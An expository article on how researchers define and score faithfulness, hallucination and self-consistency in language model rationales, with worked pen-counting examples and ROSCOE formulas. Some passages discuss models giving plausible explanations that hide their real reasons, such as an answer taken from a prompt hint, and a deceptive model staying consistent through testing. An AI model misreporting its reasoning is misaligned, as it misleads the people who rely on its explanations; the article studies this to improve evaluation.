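# Faithfulness, hallucination and self-consistency as separate scores for language model responses

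## What faithfulness, hallucination and self-consistency mean

Faithfulness, hallucination and self-consistency are three qualities that researchers score when they evaluate the explanations a language model gives for its answers. Roughly, a faithful explanation accurately reflects either how the model reached its answer or the material it was given. Hallucination is made-up content, and a self-consistent explanation does not contradict itself. Evaluators often report a separate score for each, but it is hard to tell whether these scores measure three different things or one general impression of quality, partly because researchers use each term in more than one sense.

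A *rationale* is the text in which a model gives its reasons. It can be a *chain of thought*, which comes before the answer and works towards it step by step, or a *post-hoc explanation*, which comes after the answer and justifies it. The *source* is the question and any documents the model received with it, and a reader can check the rationale against it. For example, if the source is "Dana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5. How many are left?", a rationale could be "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 7, so 7 pens are left."

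A score for a rationale can come from a person, a formula applied to the text, or a *judge model*, a language model prompted to grade or compare other models' responses. In a typical prompt from *Averaging Bias* (2026), the judge model receives a document and one sentence from a summary of it, and must answer 1 if the document supports every factual claim in the sentence and 0 otherwise.

Many evaluations only ask a person to pick the better of two responses. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, object that this choice doesn't show what made one rationale better, and that it is unclear whether such preferences reflect the quality of the rationale. They instead score twelve attributes, including faithfulness, hallucination and self-consistency. Separate scores help developers decide what to fix, since a model that invents facts needs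 a different repair from one that contradicts its own arithmetic. They also matter for safety. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive and still misreport how the model decided. A single score for overall quality would probably reward such an explanation.

### Faithfulness

Li and colleagues judge a rationale's faithfulness by whether it is "supported by the model's actual computation or the provided evidence". These are two separate criteria, and a rationale can meet one without meeting the other.

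*Process faithfulness* is whether a rationale reports the reasons that actually produced the answer. The usual citation is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the term to 1985. They mainly wanted to separate faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

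Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging it, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. On this view, human ratings of "faithfulness" measure plausibility, and the same worry applies to a judge model that sees only the text. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness to be a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. Sun's definition keeps that idea by requiring the explanation to reflect the underlying computation as closely as possible.

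*Source faithfulness* is whether the source supports what the rationale says. This sense comes from text generation, particularly summarisation, where *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) is the standard reference. A summary is faithful to its document if the document supports everything in it, regardless of how the model came to write it. The summary can paraphrase the document and include anything a reader could infer from it.

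*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives an example of an answer that is faithful to its source but may not be faithful to the process that produced it. A system that retrieves documents and cites them answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and cites a document that says so. The system may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer without the document and then found one that agreed. The document supports the claim in both cases, but the citation reflects where the answer came from only in the first. Authors do not always say which sense of faithfulness they mean, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) does. It describes the source sense as the traditional one in text generation, then adopts the process sense for its own discussion of reasoning.

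### Hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation researchers, who used it in 2019 for output that had nothing to do with the input sentence. Maynez and colleagues applied a related notion to summarisation, where a hallucination is any span of text that the document does not support. They call it *intrinsic* when the summary misrepresents material from the document, and *extrinsic* when it adds material from elsewhere.

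This is hallucination against the source, and it can be true. In one example from Maynez and colleagues, a news article about the contest for the London mayoralty never mentions the year, and a summarisation system correctly supplied "2016". They call such an addition a factual hallucination, and they were willing to tolerate it where it improved the summary. But their annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. So with the systems of 2020, an addition that the document did not support was usually also false.

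Hallucination against the world means content that is false, whatever the source says. Liu and colleagues describe how this use spread as models began to answer questions without a source document. To show how it conflicts with judging content against a source, they give the example of a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count that reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

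Their proposal is to make the reference explicit. The evaluator specifies a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world) and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources of information. Each claim $c$ in the output $y$ to an input $x$ then comes out true, false or unknown, and $y$ hallucinates if and only if

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false},$$

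where $C(y)$ is the set of claims in $y$ and $T$ is the function that assigns the truth values. This does force an evaluator to say what the standard is. It does not quite absorb the older usage, however. A claim that the document neither supports nor refutes is "unknown" here and escapes the charge, whereas Maynez and colleagues would count it. To get their verdict back, the evaluator has to add a rule that whatever the source leaves out is false.

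Other papers define these terms differently. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a set of automatic metrics for step-by-step reasoning, reserve "hallucination" for information that is absent from the problem statement and also irrelevant or wrong. They use "factuality" for agreement with the input, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) has a category of "faithfulness hallucination" that covers departures from the user's instructions, departures from the context, and logical inconsistency within the response, so hallucination includes failures of both faithfulness and self-consistency. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates hallucination (a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use) from factuality, and notes that the choice of definition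 directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

### Self-consistency

Here the senses differ in how many responses an evaluator has to look at.

*Internal consistency* can be judged from a single response. Golovneva and colleagues give a rationale a low self-consistency score if two of its steps are likely to contradict each other, and Li and colleagues also ask whether a rationale contradicts itself.

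*Cross-sample agreement* needs many responses to the same question. The name comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and there it was a way of choosing an answer and had nothing to do with grading a rationale. A language model picks its words partly at random, so repeated runs produce different chains of thought. Wang and colleagues sampled a batch of them, discarded the reasoning, and let the final answers $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ vote:

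$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of the model PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method's natural score is the share of samples that agree. Two samples with contradictory rationales still count as agreeing if both give the answer 7, and samples can agree on a wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in equivalent words, in all 15 further samples.

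*Behavioural consistency* needs responses to different inputs. An evaluator edits the question and checks whether the model's new answer fits the explanation it gave before. Researchers had introduced such checks as tests of faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the tests only compare outputs and never look at the model's internal processing, so "self-consistency" is the honest name for what they measure. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stretch the term further, to any required relation between a model's responses across inputs. If $R$ is a relation between inputs and $S$ the relation that ought then to hold between outputs, their consistency function is

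$$\phi = \mathbb{1}[R(x_1,\ldots,x_n) \to S(y_1,\ldots,y_n)] - 1,$$

which is 0 when the model is consistent and −1 when it is not. Chain-of-thought faithfulness becomes one special case among many. A reader who meets "self-consistency" in a table of results therefore has to find out what the evaluators did before the number means anything.

### Four rationales about Dana's pens

Rationale A is the sound one above. It goes from 12 to 7, and the model did reach 7 that way. Rationale B is the same but adds that the boxes came from a shop on Elm Street. Rationale C contains the step 12 − 5 = 7 but ends with 8 pens left. Rationale D matches A word for word, but the model chose 7 because the prompt hinted that it was the answer. The table shows which score each rationale should lose.

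| Sense | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process faithfulness | no loss | no loss | unclear | loses |
| Source faithfulness | no loss | loses | loses at the last step | no loss |
| Hallucination against the source | no loss | loses | loses on a strict reading | no loss |
| Hallucination against the world | no loss | loses only if the detail is false | disputed | no loss |
| Internal consistency | no loss | no loss | loses | no loss |
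| Cross-sample agreement | no loss if other samples say 7 | no loss on the answer; may lose on the claims | loses if other samples say 7 | no loss if other samples say 7 |
| Behavioural consistency | no loss | no loss | needs a test | loses if the answer follows the hint |

B is easy to score for source faithfulness but hard to score for hallucination against the world, because Dana is an invented person and there is no fact about where her boxes came from. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the result would be "unknown". Golovneva and colleagues would still mark the sentence, since it is absent from the problem and irrelevant to it.

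Evaluators are most likely to disagree about C. All of them should mark it down for internal consistency. But "8" is also false and unsupported by the source, so a strict evaluator could fail C on faithfulness and hallucination too. Another would call it a reasoning slip and leave those scores alone. On process faithfulness, the written steps lead to 7 and cannot fully explain the 8, but a reader cannot tell from the text whether the cause was a hidden reason or a simple mistake.

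An evaluator can't catch D by reading alone, but could catch it by changing the hint to 8 and asking again. In the notation of Pres and colleagues, $R$ holds because both prompts contain the same problem, $S$ requires the same answer, and a model that now answers 8 gets −1. Deleting the hint would be a weaker test, because the model might do the sum and still answer 7.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports evidence that judge models frequently apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions. A judge model might mark C down for faithfulness because the answer is wrong, even if its prompt defines faithfulness differently.

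### The statistical terms

To check whether two scores overlap, evaluators usually start with their *correlation*, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the scores move together over a set of responses. At 1 the scores always rise together, at −1 one always falls as the other rises, and near 0 there is no consistent trend. Because hallucination is a defect, a score that rises with it will have a correlation near −1 with faithfulness if the two overlap strongly.

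When several scores correlate, a statistician may try to explain the pattern by a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called *factors*. For example, pupils who do well in French tend to do well in Spanish and Italian, and a factor that might be called aptitude for languages would account for this, though the label is the statistician's guess. If the scores for faithfulness, hallucination and self-consistency all depended heavily on one factor, a single number would contain most of the information in the three, but the analysis alone could not show whether that factor was the quality of the rationales or the rater's mood.

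*Convergent validity* and *discriminant validity* are two checks that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske set out in 1959. Suppose people and a judge model each score the same rationales for faithfulness and for internal consistency. Convergent validity requires the people's faithfulness scores to correlate strongly with the judge model's. Discriminant validity requires the people's faithfulness scores to correlate less strongly with the internal consistency scores. Using more than one scoring method matters because two scores may agree merely because they come from the same judge model.

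Measures with different names can fail this check. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Rankings from benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as rankings from benchmarks of the same capability. One popular test of social bias ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias tests did.

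A *halo effect* occurs when a rater's overall impression pulls the scores for separate attributes together. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, defines it for essay marking as correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what the writers' real abilities explain. Judge models showed the effect when they gave all their sub-scores in one response, and asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) scores one criterion at a time in its main procedure for the same reason. A halo effect can look like a real factor in a table of correlations, so a high correlation between faithfulness and self-consistency is ambiguous when one rater supplied both scores.

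### What "distinct" could mean

Someone who calls the three scores distinct may mean only that their definitions differ, so one could describe a rationale that fails on one score and passes on another. The pen example shows this for some pairs of senses, because C contradicts itself and B does not, while B strays from the source in a way that A does not.

A stronger claim is that the scores differ in measurement, meaning that the numbers evaluators obtain separate the attributes. A test of discriminant validity checks this, and different definitions do not ensure it. For example, process faithfulness and source faithfulness are defined differently, but a judge model that reads only the text has no basis for scoring A and D differently on either.

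The scores might also be able to change separately. If an evaluator deletes the Elm Street sentence from B, source faithfulness should rise and internal consistency should stay the same. Similarly, height and weight correlate across adults, but a diet changes only weight. A strong correlation between two scores is evidence against separate measurement in that set of responses, but it doesn't show whether an edit could change one score without the other.

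## What the definitions imply about one another

Some of the overlap between these scores can be deduced from their definitions, without an experiment. If passing on one attribute guarantees passing on another, the two scores will be related in any set of responses that evaluators mark correctly.

### Supported steps cannot contradict each other

Source faithfulness and internal consistency can be treated as strict pass-or-fail tests. A rationale is faithful to its source if the source entails every step it asserts, and internally consistent if all its steps can be true together.

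Write $S$ for the statements in the source and $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ for the steps. The source is consistent if there is at least one situation, $w$, in which everything in $S$ is true. It entails a step, written $S \models r_i$, if the step is true in every situation in which everything in $S$ is true. Then:

$$\text{if } S \text{ is consistent and } S \models r_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } r_1, \ldots, r_n \text{ are all true in } w.$$

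Everything in $S$ is true in $w$, so each step that $S$ entails is also true in $w$. A statement and its denial cannot both be true in the same situation, so the steps cannot contradict each other.

A rationale that contradicts itself therefore has at least one step that the source does not support. In Rationale C of the pen example, the calculation gives 7 but the conclusion is 8, which is the unsupported step. In general, a contradiction alone doesn't show which steps are unsupported or how many there are.

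Internal consistency does not imply source faithfulness. For example, rationale E might read, "Each box holds 5 pens, 3 × 5 = 15, and 15 − 5 = 10, so 10 pens are left." The steps fit together, but in the source Dana's boxes hold 4 pens each, so E passes on internal consistency and fails on source faithfulness.

This has a consequence for reported rates. The share of rationales that contradict themselves cannot exceed the share with an unsupported step. If a fraction $c$ contradict themselves and a fraction $u$ contain an unsupported step, the correlation between the two verdicts is

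$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-u)}{u\,(1-c)}}.$$

With $u = 0.40$, the correlation is 0.28 when $c = 0.05$ and 0.80 when $c = 0.30$. So accurate verdicts could correlate weakly or strongly without any halo effect, depending only on how common each fault is.

The argument also applies to several responses together, because an evaluator can combine their steps into one list. If two responses contradict each other, at least one of them contains a claim that the source does not support.

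The same argument applies when a response is checked against the world instead of a source. True statements about the world cannot contradict one another, so a rationale that contradicts itself must say something false. Correctness, one of the twelve attributes listed by Li and colleagues, requires every step to be objectively correct. A rationale that actually meets that standard is therefore also self-consistent and arithmetically accurate.

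Li and colleagues also list a weaker standard, "source consistency", which only requires that a rationale not contradict the source. A rationale can meet this standard and still contradict itself. Suppose rationale F includes the claims that the pens came from a shop on Elm Street, that the shop is not on Elm Street, and that 7 pens are left. The source never mentions a shop, so neither claim about the shop contradicts it, and F passes when checked sentence by sentence. Under Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination, with the question about Dana as the reference world, both claims about the shop are "unknown" and F contains no hallucination.

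### Where the result stops holding

The result applies only to steps that a rationale *asserts*, and not every sentence asserts something. For example, this argument is sound: "Suppose 8 pens were left. Then Dana started with 13. But she started with 12, so 8 is wrong." An evaluator who treats each sentence as an assertion will mark it down on source faithfulness, because the source does not support the supposition, and on internal consistency, because 13 conflicts with 12. To score it correctly, the evaluator has to read the first two sentences as a single claim that if 8 pens were left, Dana started with 13. Retractions ("12 − 5 = 8. No, 7.") cause the same problem.

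*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in practice. A judge model checked every sentence in the chains of thought that a small reasoning model wrote while answering questions about news articles. The judge accepted 67.4% of the final answers as faithful to the article, but it accepted every sentence in only 6% of the chains. Some of the rejected sentences were merely transitional or irrelevant. When Nie and colleagues kept only the sentences most relevant to the answer, the share of fully supported chains rose to about 39%.

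Sources can be inconsistent as well. Suppose a system retrieves two documents that give different founding years for a company. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail everything, so every rationale would count as faithful. In practice, an evaluator would look for a passage that supports each step. A rationale that repeats both years has a passage for each, so it is faithful to its source even though it contradicts itself. Liu and colleagues require a policy for settling such conflicts, and once the policy has picked one year, the result holds again.

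Background knowledge raises a similar problem. Even rationale A needs arithmetic, which the question about Dana does not supply, so evaluators test each step against the source plus whatever they take for granted. The proof still works if the source and this background knowledge are consistent with each other and the evaluator assumes the same background knowledge at every step. But the two may conflict. In the Sherlock Holmes example, a rationale could take his address from the passage in one step and rely on his being fictional in the next.

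Finally, an automatic check usually returns a probability of support, so a rationale can pass at every step and still contradict itself. Suppose that, according to the source, exactly one of ten raffle tickets wins, and the evaluator accepts any step that is at least 90% likely. The claim "Ticket 1 loses" passes, as does the same claim about each of the other nine tickets. A rationale containing all ten claims, plus the claim that one ticket wins, would therefore pass, although its claims cannot all be true. A check that compares steps two at a time would miss this contradiction, because no two of the steps conflict. Averaging can also hide a contradiction from the faithfulness score. If one step in twenty is unsupported and contradicts another, the rationale could score 95% for source faithfulness and zero for internal consistency.

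### Overlap that authors write into their definitions

Many papers put these attributes into one category. *Large Language Models Hallucination* calls it "faithfulness hallucination", and *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) has the same category, in which logical inconsistency covers steps that contradict each other or the final answer. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, also counts it as hallucination when a model contradicts what it has already written. Under these definitions, self-contradiction alone makes rationale C a hallucination. If an evaluator adopts one of them and then finds that hallucination and self-contradiction occur together, that result is partly due to the definition.

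*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest scheme, with eleven types of hallucination. These include being the wrong length, leaving out a detail the task required, self-contradiction and repetition. Xu, Hu and colleagues trained a model on about 90,000 synthetic examples to name the type of each error. It correctly labelled 83% of their test responses, but it noticeably confused contradictions of the input with contradictions within the output. The entailment result gives some reason to expect this. When the input settles a question and a response gives two incompatible answers to it, at least one of them contradicts the input, so both labels fit and the model has to choose one.

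*FG-PRM* (2024), which classifies errors in mathematical reasoning, checks the model's later steps against its earlier ones, so a step counts as an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts either the user's question or an earlier step. The boundaries are a little odd, because C's ending is intrinsic, but if the model had written "12 − 5 = 8", that would be a calculation error, which is classed as extrinsic.

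*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a hallucination as any response outside a question's set of acceptable responses. The paper distinguishes errors in facts, instruction-following and logic, but counts all three as hallucinations. It also defines a model as consistent if all its responses fall inside the set, so a consistent model is one that never hallucinates.

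Their category of "procedural hallucination" also involves process faithfulness. It covers responses whose statements are all true but which the model reached through flawed reasoning or without proper evidence. Rationale D, where the model took its answer from a hint, seems to fit that description. But their formula requires that nothing in the training data support any of the statements, and the training data surely support 12 − 5 = 7, so Rationale D does not meet it.

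Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) connect all three terms in one passage of *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*. They describe faithfulness as measuring "the hallucination of explanations", and they call an explanation unfaithful if it does not match the decision, or if two explanations differ for similar inputs and outputs. Under the second condition, inconsistent explanations are unfaithful by definition. A term's scope can also change within one paper. When Nie and colleagues review earlier work, they include internal inconsistency under faithfulness hallucination. In their own study, which trains models against unsupported steps, they count only what the context contradicts or fails to support.

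*Catch Me If You Can* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations for faithfulness and plausibility, and counts an explanation as hallucinated if its plausibility is at least 4 and its faithfulness is at most 2. Every hallucinated explanation is therefore unfaithful by definition, but an unfaithful explanation with plausibility below 4 is not counted as hallucinated.

Both scores start at 1 and add points for features of the text. An explanation gains faithfulness points for sharing enough keywords with the question, containing the model's answer, having enough word overlap between consecutive steps, and using a connective such as "because". It gains plausibility points for reaching 10 tokens (words or pieces of words), reaching 20, using markers such as "first" and "second", reusing keywords from the question, and having word overlap between adjacent sentences. So 20 tokens and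 two markers are enough for a plausibility of 4. Neither formula compares claims with a source or examines how the model computed its answer. Because both scores reward reused keywords and word overlap, they should tend to rise together, which makes the combination that counts as hallucination rare. Sahoo and colleagues found it in 0.5% of 999 explanations from a small model, and the scoring formulas probably explain part of that low rate.

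The definition of faithfulness by Li and colleagues has a different problem, because it joins its two criteria, the model's computation and the evidence, with "or". Read literally, the definition allows any rationale that meets either one. B passes because the model did calculate that way, even though it made up the shop on Elm Street. D passes because the source supports every word of it, even though the model used the hint. A rationale fails only if it meets neither criterion, as D would with the invented shop added. If a judge model treats the "or" as "and", B and D both fail. The prompt that Li and colleagues wrote for their judge models supplies only the question and the rationale, so a judge model cannot check the computation. It can only check the rationale against the source, which is nearly the same test as for hallucination.

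### Whether a faithful explanation has to be consistent

Parcalabescu and Frank link process faithfulness to self-consistency, which they call "a necessary, but not sufficient test for faithfulness". They use "self-consistency" mainly to mean behavioural consistency.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue persuasively that self-consistency is not sufficient for faithfulness. A model learns to produce answers and explanations that look right, but the computation behind the explanation may differ from the computation behind the answer, and the two may not even share parameters. A deceptive model could stay consistent throughout testing. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the evaluator to a policeman who may have to question a suspect for hours before the story breaks down. A model may pass only because nobody has yet found the edit that would expose an inconsistency.

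The "necessary" half matters more for evaluators because it would let them treat a failed check as proof of unfaithfulness. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes one of the earliest checks of this kind, which removes the information that an explanation calls important and tests whether the prediction changes. But suppose a film review calls the plot dull and the acting clumsy, and a model labels it negative, truthfully citing "dull". If "dull" is removed, "clumsy" may still be enough to keep the label negative. The explanation would then fail the check because it was incomplete, even though what it reported was true.

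*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) gives a more direct counterexample. A model answers two questions about one image. Asked whether there is an animal, it answers yes, because there is a dog. Asked whether it can see a Husky, it answers no, because there is no dog. The explanations contradict each other, but both may be faithful if the model detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second. Camburu and colleagues conclude that an inconsistent pair reveals an unfaithful explanation, a faulty decision process, or both, and that further investigation is needed to tell which.

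Camburu and colleagues also looked for contradictory explanations from a real model, which classifies pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction and explains each classification. They reversed its explanations, for example by deleting "not", and trained a second model to find inputs that would make the first produce the reversed versions. From 9,824 test items, they estimated that they had found about 443 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations with realistic inputs. In one pair, the model justified one label by saying that snowboarding is done outside and another by saying that it is not. A separate network in this system chose the label from the explanation alone, so the explanation was the basis for the label. Faulty reasoning is therefore a likelier cause of the contradictions than unfaithful explanations, though Camburu and colleagues did not try to determine which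 it was.

An unstable model causes the same problem on a larger scale. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) points out that when a model's behaviour changes steeply between similar inputs, faithful explanations reflect those changes and so look unstable too. This is a reason to doubt the second condition of Mei and colleagues, under which such explanations would be unfaithful.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a model's inconsistency lowers its faithfulness score. The paper scores a model's explanations by how much they help other models predict its answers to similar questions, where 100% means that the explanations remove every error the predictors would otherwise make. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%. Based on repeated samples of its answers, the paper calculates that even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would score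 only 77.8%. About 22 points of the shortfall therefore arise because the model changes its own answers, which would happen however faithful each explanation was. For gemma-3-27B-it, the score was 34.9% and the ceiling was 91.0%. Instability accounts for less than half of the shortfall in both models.

Inconsistency is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness when an explanation states a general rule. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to do nothing, citing the principle that it should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The principle should have applied to both cases, whereas the dog explanations only described what was in the image. However, Mayne and colleagues took only one answer per question in their main test, and a model whose principle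 varies between answers could still explain each answer faithfully. Asking both questions many times would help to distinguish this variation from a preference that the explanations omit.

Whether a faithful rationale must be internally consistent depends on whether it describes the model's reasoning or carries it out on the page. Suppose a model computes 7 by one route and 8 by another, then answers 8. A description might read, "One calculation gave 7, another gave 8, and I answered 8." This doesn't contradict itself, and no true description can, because the entailment result applies with the facts about the computation as the source. But a chain of thought usually makes claims about pens rather than computation. If it followed this model's reasoning closely, it would read "12 − 5 = 7, so 8 pens are left", as in rationale C. If that counts as an accurate record of confused reasoning, then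 a faithful rationale can contradict itself. Internal consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness in literal reports about the process, but not in chains of thought read as records of it.

### Which combinations are possible

In the table, a rationale passes on hallucination if it contains none. Letters refer to the rationales about Dana's pens.

| First test / second test | Both pass | Only the first passes | Only the second passes | Both fail |
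|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source faithfulness / internal consistency | A | Impossible if the source is consistent | B, E | C |
| No contradiction of the source / internal consistency | A | F | E | C |
| Source faithfulness / hallucination against the source, read strictly | A | Impossible | Impossible | B, C, E |
| Source faithfulness / hallucination against the world | True claim from the source | False claim copied from the source | True addition to the source | False addition to the source |
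| Hallucination against the world / internal consistency | Wholly true rationale | Impossible if every claim is true or false | Coherent falsehood | Self-contradiction |
| Faithfulness with "or", as in Li and colleagues / hallucination against the source, read strictly | A, D | B | Impossible | D with the invented shop |
| Faithfulness above 2 / hallucination, both as in Sahoo and colleagues | Any explanation with faithfulness above 2 | Impossible | Unfaithful and unconvincing | Unfaithful and convincing |
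| Process faithfulness / source faithfulness | A | B | D | D with the invented shop |
| Process faithfulness / internal consistency | A | C, as a record of confused reasoning; impossible for a literal report | D | C, if a hidden hint caused the 8 |
| Process faithfulness / behavioural consistency | A | The two dog explanations | Hidden reason that no edit has exposed | D, if the answer follows the hint |
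| Process faithfulness / cross-sample agreement | A, if other samples say 7 | Honest account of an answer that varies between runs | D, if every sample says 7 | Made-up reason for an answer that varies between runs |

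## Metrics computed from the text of a rationale

Under these definitions, a rationale can fail on one attribute and pass on another, at least for most pairs of attributes. Measuring how often that happens requires scores that each respond to only one fault. An obvious approach is to give each attribute its own formula, as Golovneva and colleagues did in ROSCOE, which contains 18 formulas. Every score runs from 0 to 1 and higher is always better, so a high Hallucination score means that the rationale contains little hallucination.

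The formulas use only text. They can address source faithfulness, hallucination against the source and internal consistency, but not process faithfulness, so rationales A and D from the pen example must get the same scores.

### The formulas

ROSCOE measures support from the source by similarity of meaning. An *embedding model* turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), and sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ROSCOE compares step $h_i$ of the rationale with every sentence $s_j$ of the source, keeps the highest cosine and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The result is the step's *alignment* with the source:

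$$a_i = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}.$$

Faithfulness-Step is the mean alignment over the $N$ steps:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i.$$

The Hallucination score also needs a reference solution, which is a correct rationale for the same question. If $b_i$ is the alignment of step $i$ with the reference, then

$$H = 1 - \max_i\,(1-a_i)(1-b_i).$$

A step lowers this score substantially only if it resembles neither the source nor the reference. Golovneva and colleagues included the reference to avoid penalizing relevant common knowledge that the question leaves out, such as the number of inches in a foot.

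The two consistency scores use an NLI model, a classifier that labels a pair of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. If $p(x,y)$ is the probability it gives to contradiction, then

$$\text{Self-Consistency} = 1 - \max_{j<i}\, p(h_i,h_j), \qquad \text{Source-Consistency} = 1 - \max_{i,j}\, p(h_i,s_j).$$

One bad pair is enough to ruin either score, whereas Faithfulness-Step averages a bad step with the good ones.

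### A worked example

Suppose a rationale has three steps with these alignments:

| Step | Alignment with source, $a_i$ | Alignment with reference, $b_i$ | $(1-a_i)(1-b_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.2250 |

Faithfulness-Step is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.80, and Hallucination is 1 − 0.225 = 0.775. If the reference solution contained the fact used in step 3, so that $b_3$ rose to 0.95, the last product would fall to 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 and Hallucination would rise to 0.9775. Faithfulness-Step would stay at 0.80 because it does not use the reference.

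Self-Consistency uses neither column. If the NLI model gives a 90% probability that steps 2 and 3 contradict each other and lower probabilities for the other pairs, Self-Consistency is 0.10 with either reference solution.

The original Hallucination score of 0.775 is close to the lowest possible score if no cosine is negative. In that case, every alignment is at least 0.5, so no product can exceed 0.25 and the score cannot fall below 0.75. It would therefore be a mistake to read 0.775 as "mostly free of hallucination".

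### Which scores share an ingredient

Faithfulness-Step and Hallucination both use $a_i$, which ties them together before anyone has scored a rationale. The shortfalls from perfect alignment, $1-a_i$, add up to $N(1-F)$, so no single shortfall can exceed that total. Multiplying it by $1-b_i$, which is at most 1, cannot make it larger. Therefore

$$H \ge 1 - N(1-F).$$

If a rationale has three steps and a Faithfulness-Step of 0.95, its Hallucination score must be at least 0.85. This minimum drops as faithfulness falls or the rationale gets longer, and with 20 steps, a Faithfulness-Step of 0.95 no longer guarantees a Hallucination score above zero. A high Hallucination score doesn't guarantee a high Faithfulness-Step either. If every step has a source alignment of 0.55 and a reference alignment of 0.95, Faithfulness-Step is 0.55 and Hallucination is 0.9775. The two scores can therefore differ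 when a good solution needs a lot of outside knowledge, but a positive correlation between them would partly result from how they are calculated.

Other pairs of metrics in ROSCOE overlap more. Informativeness-Step is meant to measure how well a rationale uses the information in the source. It is the average of Faithfulness-Step and the same calculation run from the source to the steps.

Self-Consistency and Source-Consistency share no terms, but they rely on the same NLI model, so a weakness in that model can affect both. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found that evaluators often use one model to score several criteria. They warn that a model tuned for one criterion may do poorly on another.

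### How Golovneva and colleagues tested the formulas

They began with nine types of error: grammar, factuality (a detail that doesn't match the input), hallucination, redundancy, repetition, missing steps, coherency, commonsense and arithmetic. They then tested the metrics on two kinds of data.

The first kind came from six datasets with correct rationales, covering science, logic and mathematics. A program damaged half of the rationales using 12 rules, such as negating a step, shuffling the steps, or inserting a step from an unrelated rationale to imitate hallucination. The second kind came from five datasets of 151 to 210 examples each, with rationales written by language models, mostly GPT-3. Five expert annotators marked the errors. Golovneva and colleagues had found it hard to get accurate annotations from crowd workers, even when paying more than $30 an hour on average.

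To compare a metric with these labels, they used *Somers' D*. Take every pair that consists of one rationale with the error and one without it. If the metric scores the clean rationale higher in $C$ pairs and the faulty one higher in $R$ pairs, then

$$D = \frac{C - R}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

D is 1 when the metric ranks every clean rationale above every faulty one, 0 when it does no better than chance, and negative when it tends to rank the faulty ones higher. With 10 clean and 10 faulty rationales there are 100 pairs, and a metric that ranks 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly has a D of 0.60.

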